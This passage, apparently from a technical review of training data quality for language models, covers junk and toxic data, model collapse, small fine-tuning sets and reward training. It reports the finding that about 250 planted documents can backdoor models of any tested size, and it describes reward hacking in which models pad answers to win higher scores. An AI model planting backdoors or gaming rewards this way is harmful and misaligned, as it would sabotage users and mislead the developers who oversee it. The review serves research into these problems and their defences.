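The best treatment used 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The evidence for this is thin, because they deliberately chose general-purpose data for the treatment. Examples with fully worked reasoning are the obvious remedy for a model that skips reasoning, and might well have repaired more of the damage.

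### How much of the damage comes from junk

The psychopathy scores are poor evidence that training on junk posts gives models a darker personality. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on control posts, so about half of the rise did not depend on junk. A half-and-half mixture gave a score of 29.4, lower than control posts alone. None of the Qwen models scored above 13 after M1 junk, and Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

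The safety results have a similar weakness. Under the M2 definition, AdvBench risk rose from 61.4 to 83.8 with control posts and to 84.4 with junk, so continued training on either kind of post accounted for nearly all of the increase. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

To separate the effect of junk from that of further training, the team also trained Llama 3 8B on the same number of tokens from C4 and from random posts:

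| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts without engagement (M1 control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (M1 junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web text (C4) lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, more than half of the 20-point drop after training on junk. Random posts were no worse for reasoning than C4, but they lowered the score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, much more, probably because posts are short and give a model no practice with long texts. Short, popular posts lowered the reasoning score by about 9 points more than either C4 or random posts did, which is the best evidence that junk itself has an effect.

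M1 combines length with popularity, so the team also tested each separately. On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the gap between junk and control data was 10.0 points when they selected posts by length, 16.6 by popularity and 14.9 by both. Length mattered more than popularity for RULER, and much more for safety. The model doesn't see the number of likes, so popularity must correlate with something in the wording. M1 junk was angrier and more negative on average than the control posts, which may partly explain the effect, though Xing and colleagues do not claim to have shown this.

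The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, the training setting that determines how far each step moves the parameters. With a tenth of the usual rate, the RULER gap between junk and control data shrank from 18.7 to 4.3 points, although the model also learned less from the posts. With ten times the usual rate, even the control posts reduced the RULER score to 40.3. The gap on ARC-Challenge without reasoning hardly changed at the lower rate, so this effect, though smaller, looks more robust.

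The junk set contained only 1.22 million tokens of posts. Meta had pretrained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, about 12 million times as many. The posts would probably have made no noticeable difference if they had been spread through the original training data. They had an effect because they came last and made up all of the new data. Xing and colleagues say they studied updates to existing models and did not try to simulate pretraining from scratch.

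The researchers also tested Llama 3 70B, whose score on ARC-Challenge without reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk data. They report no control run for this model, so the further training itself may have caused some of the fall. No one seems to have independently replicated the study so far. The study is fairly good evidence that short, popular posts are a bad choice for updating a model of this kind, but not that social media text causes lasting decline in models generally.

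### Junk facts and the storage of knowledge

In an earlier experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mixed junk data into pretraining itself. For *Physics of Language Models*, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because they had generated the facts, they could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

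The researchers then added seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk was biographies in the same form, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. Most of these people never appeared in the training data, and hardly any appeared often enough for the model to learn about them. Each useful fact still came up 100 times, and training took eight times as long, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk and as few as 5 million with it.

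Longer training helped only slowly. The next table compares the useful knowledge stored with the amount stored after 100 exposures without junk:

| Exposures to each useful fact, with junk | Training length, compared with no junk | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 times | down to 1/20 |
| 300 | 24 times | about 1/3 |
| 600 | 48 times | about 2/3 |
| 1,000 | 80 times | about 3/4 |

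Very repetitive junk did no harm. When the extra biographies described only 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they did without junk, probably because they soon learned the facts about those people and had nothing more to learn from the junk.

Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography. With 300 exposures, the models matched the result obtained without junk data. The models learned during training, without being told, that text after the marker was worth storing. For real web pages, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, could serve as the marker.

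In the Stanford experiments, shuffled pages did little harm to larger models, probably because such pages are easy to recognise. A biography of someone who will never appear again looks just like a useful one, so the model keeps adjusting its parameters to fit facts it will never use. Real web junk lies between these extremes. Some of it, such as product listings, looks nothing like an encyclopaedia article, but a careless summary of a historical event may look much like a careful one. The factor of 20 is therefore a worst case for short training on artificial data.

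### Toxic text as useful training data

Some bad text may be worth keeping. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it. A quality filter made the model worse at recognising toxic text and, surprisingly, more likely to produce it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard University (2025) studied what happens when developers try to make a model less toxic after pretraining. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and varied the share of the data that came from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, from 0% to 25%. They trained two models for each mixture.

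Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so some concepts overlap. In a small artificial experiment, the Harvard group found that a rare pattern overlapped with others more than a common one did. They reason that if toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing the model away from it may also disturb unrelated concepts.

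To push their models away from toxicity, they used a method called inference-time intervention, or steering. They first found the directions that best distinguish toxic text from harmless text, then shifted the model's activations away from toxicity as it wrote. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the loss on ordinary web text:

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
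|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Strong steering gave it the lowest toxicity scores in the table but made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. At a loss of about 2.85, it was less toxic than the C4 model on one set of prompts and slightly more toxic on the other.

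The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation, a standard training method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the model without 4chan data scored 38.9 on the ToxiGen prompts and the one with 10% scored 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the difference was small (39.3 against 37.6). The best share of 4chan data was 10% to 15%, and larger shares made toxicity harder to remove.

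Li and colleagues also report that the 4chan model's safeguards were harder to break than the C4 model's. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 77 of 200 harmful prompts (38.5%) for the 4chan model and 92 (46%) for the C4 model, a difference that could be due to chance.

The result is good evidence that a model can use toxic examples to learn what to avoid, at least at this small size. But the benefit depends on the later treatment, and a developer who releases the model without that treatment has only made it more toxic. Adding more falsehoods may not help a model to identify them, because a plausible falsehood, unlike abuse, is not easy to recognise from its wording.

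### A fixed number of planted documents

The 4chan posts made up a tenth of the data, but an attacker may need far less to sabotage a model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to change how the model behaves. The result can be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make models harder to poison as training sets grew.

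*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor barely changed with model size. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

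In further experiments, the team varied the share of poisoned text and compared models trained on the same number of poisoned documents. The share made little difference. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the number of clean ones.

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate varied between runs, and they could not establish why.

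The backdoor in the main experiments only made the models produce gibberish. More complicated behaviour might take more documents, and the number needed might not stay constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. But the evidence within the range tested is strong, because it comes from 72 models trained from scratch. Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the trigger phrase appears.

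### Text generated by other models

Individual pages of AI-written text can look fine, but training on large amounts of it can still harm a model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as the decline in performance when each generation of models trains on more and more text from earlier ones.

A simple statistical model shows how this can happen. The first round fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, and each later round fits a new curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. The standard estimate of the spread (the variance) is on average 1% too low each time, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original. Unusual values disappear first, and later rounds cannot bring them back. A language model trained on its predecessor's text can lose rare words and facts in much the same way.

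When models are trained on the output of earlier models, the effect depends on whether the original data is kept. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), the error grows without limit if each generation's output replaces the previous data, but not if it is added to a growing collection that still includes the original. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the collection, so its errors have less effect. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise argues that keeping all the data makes the error level off rather than just delaying collapse.

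*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, reporting that mixtures of real and synthetic data generally still cause degradation unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. It also finds that larger models degrade more if the synthetic data differ greatly from the real data. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. A model's error can level off, which avoids collapse in one sense, but remain higher than with real data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* also keeps the total amount of data fixed in its comparison, so synthetic examples replace real ones.

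Developers can usually collect new human writing as well. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that adding enough new real data in each round prevents collapse, but that performance declines once the amount of synthetic data passes a threshold. The useful rewritten pages in Nemotron-CC and the German experiments are consistent with these findings, since a model wrote them from real pages and they did not replace the rest of the web data.

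### What more clean text can dilute

Clean text dilutes bad text mainly when the two deal with the same thing. Suppose that, after a certain kind of prompt, the training data contain b bad continuations and g good ones. As in the example of antibiotics and viruses, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the bad ones a probability of

b / (b + g)

If the training data contains 250 false statements and 750 true ones on a question, the probability of a false answer is 25%. Adding 9,000 true statements on the same question would reduce it to 2.5%. Adding a trillion tokens about other subjects would leave it at 25%. Using ten times as much text from the same source would also leave it at 25%, because that text would contain 2,500 false statements and 7,500 true ones.

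Adding more text therefore works best against occasional mistakes about facts that many other pages state correctly. It does not help with a misconception that is more common on the web than the correct answer, unless the added text is more accurate than the existing text. A backdoor is the extreme case because nobody else uses the attacker's phrase, so g is zero and the probability of the bad behaviour stays at 100% however much clean text the developer adds. The formula leaves out the minimum number of examples a model needs to learn the pattern, and 100 documents were probably below that minimum.

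Junk facts in the same form as useful ones take up model parameters that could otherwise store the useful facts. Repeating the useful facts more often can make up for this, but labelling text with its source does so with much less training. Junk that a model can easily distinguish from good text takes up very little of this capacity and mainly wastes the compute used to train on it.

The formula also ignores the order of training, although text that comes late can have an influence far beyond its share of the total. Llama 3 had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens when 1.22 million tokens of posts changed its behaviour. Training on clean text after poisoning gradually weakened a backdoor.

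## Fine-tuning experiments: when a small curated set is enough

Developers also take advantage of the strong influence that text has late in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining, a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. The objective is still to predict the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

A pretrained model may be able to explain how to boil an egg, yet continue a question about eggs with three more questions, as a web page might. A few examples can train it to answer instead, but they can't teach it a language that barely appeared in its pretraining data. The number of examples needed therefore depends on whether fine-tuning has to add knowledge or only bring out what the model learned in pretraining.

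### LIMA: 1,000 examples for a chatbot

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", they fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens). They took 750 from question-and-answer forums, how-to articles and Reddit stories, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from a collection of language tasks. They used an answer from the forum Stack Exchange only if it was the top answer, scored at least 10, and was not very short, very long or in the first person.

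Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They preferred LIMA's answers more often than those of a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%.

In further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples raised the grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement. The filter removed answers under 1,200 characters, so part of the gain could have come from ChatGPT grading longer answers higher. Training on varied questions also gave better results than training on how-to questions alone. As training went on, the models got worse at predicting held-out answers while the grades for their own answers rose,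 so loss was not a guide to answer quality.

A small set still leaves gaps. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, and the model gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 malicious prompts. A few more examples can fill some gaps. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

### s1 and LIMO: the same idea for mathematics

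In early 2025, two groups tried this with reasoning models, which write out a long trace of working before they answer. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000, including 384 they had taken earlier from sources they trusted.

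In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They collected solutions from people and from several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and chose the ones that were well organised, explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work.

Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

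| Tested by | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 team | None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 team | Random selection | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1 team | Selection for variety only | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 |
| s1 team | Full selection method | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1 team | Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |
| LIMO team | None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO team | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
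| LIMO team | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| LIMO team | LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

These were strong results at the time, when OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.6% on the same AIME problems. The two teams' AIME scores for the model before fine-tuning differ by 10 points, so only comparisons within each team's results are reliable.

The s1 result is the cleaner comparison, because the small set came from the large one. It shows that 1,000 well-chosen examples can roughly match the full 59,000, with 7 hours of processor time instead of 394. It doesn't show that the small set does better, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the whole pool.

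The datasets in the LIMO comparison differ in more than size. NuminaMath's solutions are worked answers without long reasoning traces, and training on them made the model worse, so the low scores come from the kind of data. The comparison with OpenThoughts is fairer, but its examples cover code, science and puzzles as well as math.

Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of quality better by training on solutions of five quality levels to the same 500 problems. The model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH500 than the one trained on the worst. In another experiment, training on 500 hard problems gave an AIME score 16 points higher than training on 500 easy ones. However, the hard problems came from past AIME exams, so some of that gain may come from practice on the same kind of test.

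### Larger sets that kept improving models

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build reasoning data, most with 31,600 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores rose steadily between 316 and 31,600 examples, so the team expanded the dataset to 1.2 million. The resulting model outperformed models the team had trained from the same base using LIMO or a later version of the s1 set.

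The project's successive models, all of about 7 billion parameters, show gains from both quantity and quality:

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

Between the last two models, the data grew by only a fifth, but the AIME 2025 score rose by 14.6 points. Most of that gain probably came from a better recipe. Between earlier models, the recipe and the data size changed together, so those comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

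A result from February 2026 complicates any count of examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fixed the number of training updates at 51,200, one example per update, and varied how often each example came up. These are the average accuracies of Olmo3-7B on two AIME exams and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

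| Passes | Different examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% |

In pretraining, repeating text helps at most as much as adding new text, but here it helped far more. One reason is that models finished only 24% of their answers after one pass, compared with 89% after 32, and a model that never stops writing can't give a final answer. Too much repetition can still hurt, as with Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues also note that the LIMO team trained for 15 passes and the s1 team for five. A small set can therefore look better than a large one partly because the model has made more passes over it.

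More examples also helped when the number of passes stayed the same. With traces from Qwen3-8B and 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%.

### Filters for reasoning data

Choosing good questions helped in the OpenThoughts experiments. Average scores differed by 17 points between the best and worst sources of coding questions, and using two good sources worked better than mixing 16. Keeping questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, worked better than filtering with the classifiers commonly used for pretraining data.

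Filtering the answers did not help. For mathematics, the average score was 41.6 with randomly selected answers and 40.0 with answers a GPT model had verified. Muennighoff and colleagues found that only 53.6% of the solutions in their set were correct. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on traces with right final answers and another on traces with wrong ones. After 16 passes through the data, the second model scored slightly higher on two of three tests. They suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems. Another likely reason is that a trace of several thousand tokens can contain many sound steps and a single error that makes the final answer wrong.

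Guha and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning on traces from QwQ-32B, although another teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher on average than QwQ-32B itself.

Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, compared three filters for training data on Llama 3.1 8B, averaging accuracy over seven text tasks. Keeping only examples that the teacher model had answered correctly gave 44.7%, keeping only those that the student model had got wrong gave 43.9%, and using a language model as judge gave 41.0%. The published baseline of 42.8% has exactly the same scores as a model trained on answers without reasoning, so the fairer comparison is with training on all the reasoning unfiltered, which gave 41.8%. The best filter improved on that by about three points. Adding a reversed version of each problem, with its own reasoning, raised the average to 66.5%, a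 far larger gain than from any filter.

### A theory of when less is more

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) uses a much simpler learner to try to explain these conflicting results. Each example is a list of d random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. The true label is the sign of x · w*, so it depends on which side of a flat boundary x lies. A generator labels the training examples using its own boundary, defined by w_g, and an oracle selects examples using a third, defined by w_o.

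The angle between two boundaries determines how often they give different labels. A generator whose boundary is 18° off gives the wrong label to 18/180, or 10%, of examples. An example is hard if it lies close to the oracle's boundary and easy if it lies far away. In the version meant to resemble LIMO and s1, the oracle also discards every example whose label differs from its own. A linear classifier then learns from the remaining examples, and the theory gives the classifier's exact error when d and the number of examples are very large.

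One theorem assumes unlimited data and an excellent oracle, and compares ways of keeping the same share of examples. Keeping the hardest examples is best if the generator is excellent, and keeping the easiest is best if it is poor. In simulations with limited data, Dohmatob and colleagues compared the whole set with hard and random subsets. The whole set did best when examples were scarce or the generator was weak, and a small hard subset did best only when examples were plentiful and the generator was strong.

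These three invented cases are worked out from the theory's formulas, without regularisation. Each example has 200 numbers, and a perfect oracle selects examples by difficulty alone. The last three columns give the classifier's error.

| Training labels | Examples | Whole set | Hardest half | Easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 20,000 | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| All correct | 100 | 34% | 44% | 31% |
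| 10% wrong | Unlimited | 10% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

With 20,000 correct examples, the classifier can place the boundary roughly, and examples close to it are the most useful for refining it. Keeping only the hardest 2,000 would lower the error further, to 0.4%. With 100 examples, even the boundary's rough direction is uncertain, and examples far from the boundary are more useful for estimating that direction. Discarding the easy half raises the error from 34% to 44%.

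In the third case, the wrong labels cluster near the boundary. About 20% of the labels in the hard half are wrong, compared with about 0.3% in the easy half. More data of the same kind would not help, because the classifier would only copy the generator's boundary more exactly.

The third case also qualifies the simulations, in which the whole set always beat a hard subset when the generator was weak. Those simulations gave the oracle the same error rate as the generator. With a perfect oracle, either half beats the whole set. The benefit of selection therefore depends on both how good the labels are and whether the oracle is more accurate than they are.

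The researchers tested the theory on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A model trained on some or all of the collection served as both generator and oracle, labelling images and choosing which to keep for training a new model. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. In the second case, the new model came close to one trained on the true labels. In a further test, where each new model trained on its predecessor's labels, performance declined if the models used every image but stayed stable if they used only hard, valid ones.

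The change from easy to hard agrees with the theory and is good evidence that the best selection depends on the generator. But the amount of data and the quality of the generator rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Why the fine-tuning studies disagree

Dohmatob and colleagues treat the base model as the generator. They argue that Qwen2.5 is already strong on most AIME problems, so a small, hard set is enough to refine its abilities, but that it is weak on the hardest problems and needs more data for those. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, reports accuracy on hard AIME problems of 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. A different set of 114,000 examples gave 47.9%, so the source of the examples mattered too.

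The evidence for the small set is weaker than the s1 paper's summary suggests. The paper lists 56.7% for 1,000 examples and 53.3% for the full 59,000, but the first figure comes from a run in which the model was made to think longer by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. Without that, the small set scored 50.0%. In the s1 experiments, therefore, the selected examples never clearly beat the whole pool.

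The base model is also an odd choice of generator, because other models wrote most of the traces. The theory fits better if the generator is the teacher model that wrote them. Extra examples should then help while the set is small if the teacher is strong, but soon stop helping if it is weak, which is roughly what Kopiczko and colleagues found. On this reading, LIMO and OpenThoughts can both be right. Hard questions are worth choosing, but adding more than a few hundred may still help if the teacher is good.

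The theory does not explain why wrong answers do so little harm, or why QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. It reduces each example to one label that is right or wrong, while a reasoning trace also shows how to plan, check and finish an answer. Its classifier solves for the best fit directly, so the theory can't explain the benefit of repetition either.

Most importantly, it omits pretraining, since its classifier starts without any knowledge. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design as Qwen2.5, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5. They don't give the older model's scores before fine-tuning, but it can't have gained more than 10 points on AIME, while Qwen2.5 gained about 40. Qwen2.5 had seen more and better mathematics and code in pretraining, so the small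 set's success evidently depended on a very large pretraining set.

The best style of example can differ between models. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality? (2026)* compares versions of the same reasoning data on two Polish models. Wordy reasoning more than doubled Bielik-11B's coding score but cut PLLuM-8B's by 73% to 96%. A quality score for fine-tuning data that ignores which model is being trained would be wrong for one of them.

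## Reward training: when longer answers score higher

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a chatbot further with reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model controls the length of the text, and a longer answer can score higher even if it is no better.

### Preference data and reward models

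A program can check the answer to most mathematics problems, but not the answer to a request for travel advice. For such requests, developers collect preference data, which consist of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, the users of a forum or another language model. A reward model then learns from these records to give any answer a single number, R. The usual training method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

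P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The formula does not include the reason for a preference, so any feature that helps predict the winner can raise the reward.

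Length is one such feature. Researchers had noticed that answers grow longer during reward training, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the growth to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue in which a model wrote both the good and the bad replies).

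| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reward training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after reward training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Longer answers won only slightly more often in the training pairs, but the reward models learned a strong preference for them. To find out how, Singhal and colleagues looked at how confidently the reward model predicted the winner of each pair. On most pairs it had almost no confidence either way, so it had apparently not learned what made one answer better. Where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, which is easier to learn to recognise than an accurate or helpful one. Most of its confident mistakes also came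 from favouring the longer answer.

### How padding beats a better answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, describe this length bias with a simple sum:

reward = quality + ρ × length

Here ρ is the reward for each extra token. With an invented ρ of 0.01, a padded answer can beat a better short one:

| Answer | Quality | Tokens | Length bonus | Reward |
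|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.0 | 80 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Padded | 2.5 | 200 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

On quality alone, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the padded answer a 38% chance of winning. The length bonus raises that to 67%. Fifty extra tokens are enough to make up for half a point of quality, and a model can add more tokens to any answer.

Real reward models can score a long answer with a false claim above a short, correct one. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) gave a reward model two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. The short answer correctly explained that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. The long one had bold text and several paragraphs, and included a made-up "autumn hormone". The model scored the long answer slightly higher, at −3.031 against −3.047.

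A gap that small would hardly matter in a single comparison, but reinforcement learning amplifies it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one, so that the model does not drift too far. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and quality is unrelated to length, the average length then rises by

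ρ × s² / β

Suppose ρ is 0.001, s is 50 tokens and β is 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' main runs. An answer 50 tokens longer than an equally good one would win 51.2% of comparisons. Few people would notice this bias in the data, yet it would lengthen the average answer by 62.5 tokens. This is an example of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way models earn reward without improving.

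### A reward for length alone

If reward models mostly measure length, a formula that measures only length should work nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on length and is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. Language models, standing in for human judges, compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Models trained with the length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

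The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens per answer. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length had therefore improved something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the divergence penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. The experiment is strong evidence that these reward models added little beyond a word count, but weaker evidence that the answers didn't really improve.

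### GRPO and GR3

Newer reward models are better, but answers still grow. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no separate model to estimate how well an answer should have scored. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers have rewards of 4.5, 3.8, 3.8 and 3.1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. If the first is the padded answer from the earlier example, the model learns to pad.

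Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared GRPO with a corrected version, GR3 (group relative reward rescaling). They trained two Qwen3 models without their reasoning mode, using a reward model from the Skywork family, and tested them on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
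|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 13.4 points and doubled the length of its answers. GR3 raised the score by 15.6 points with almost no change in length. So the model did not need the extra thousand tokens to score higher, and this reward model must measure much besides length. For the smaller model, GRPO nearly tripled the length of AlpacaEval answers, but the score fell.

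GR3 replaces the reward R, which in this experiment lies between 0 and 1, with

R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

where α sets the strength of the correction. A more obvious correction would subtract a fixed amount per token, but a model can then score well by writing almost nothing. Here is an invented group with an average length of 1,000 tokens, an α of one third and, for comparison, a penalty of 0.001 per token:

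| Answer | Tokens | R | After subtracting the penalty | Under GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but long | 1,950 | 0.9 | −1.05 | 0.55 |
| Good | 1,000 | 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Useless | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

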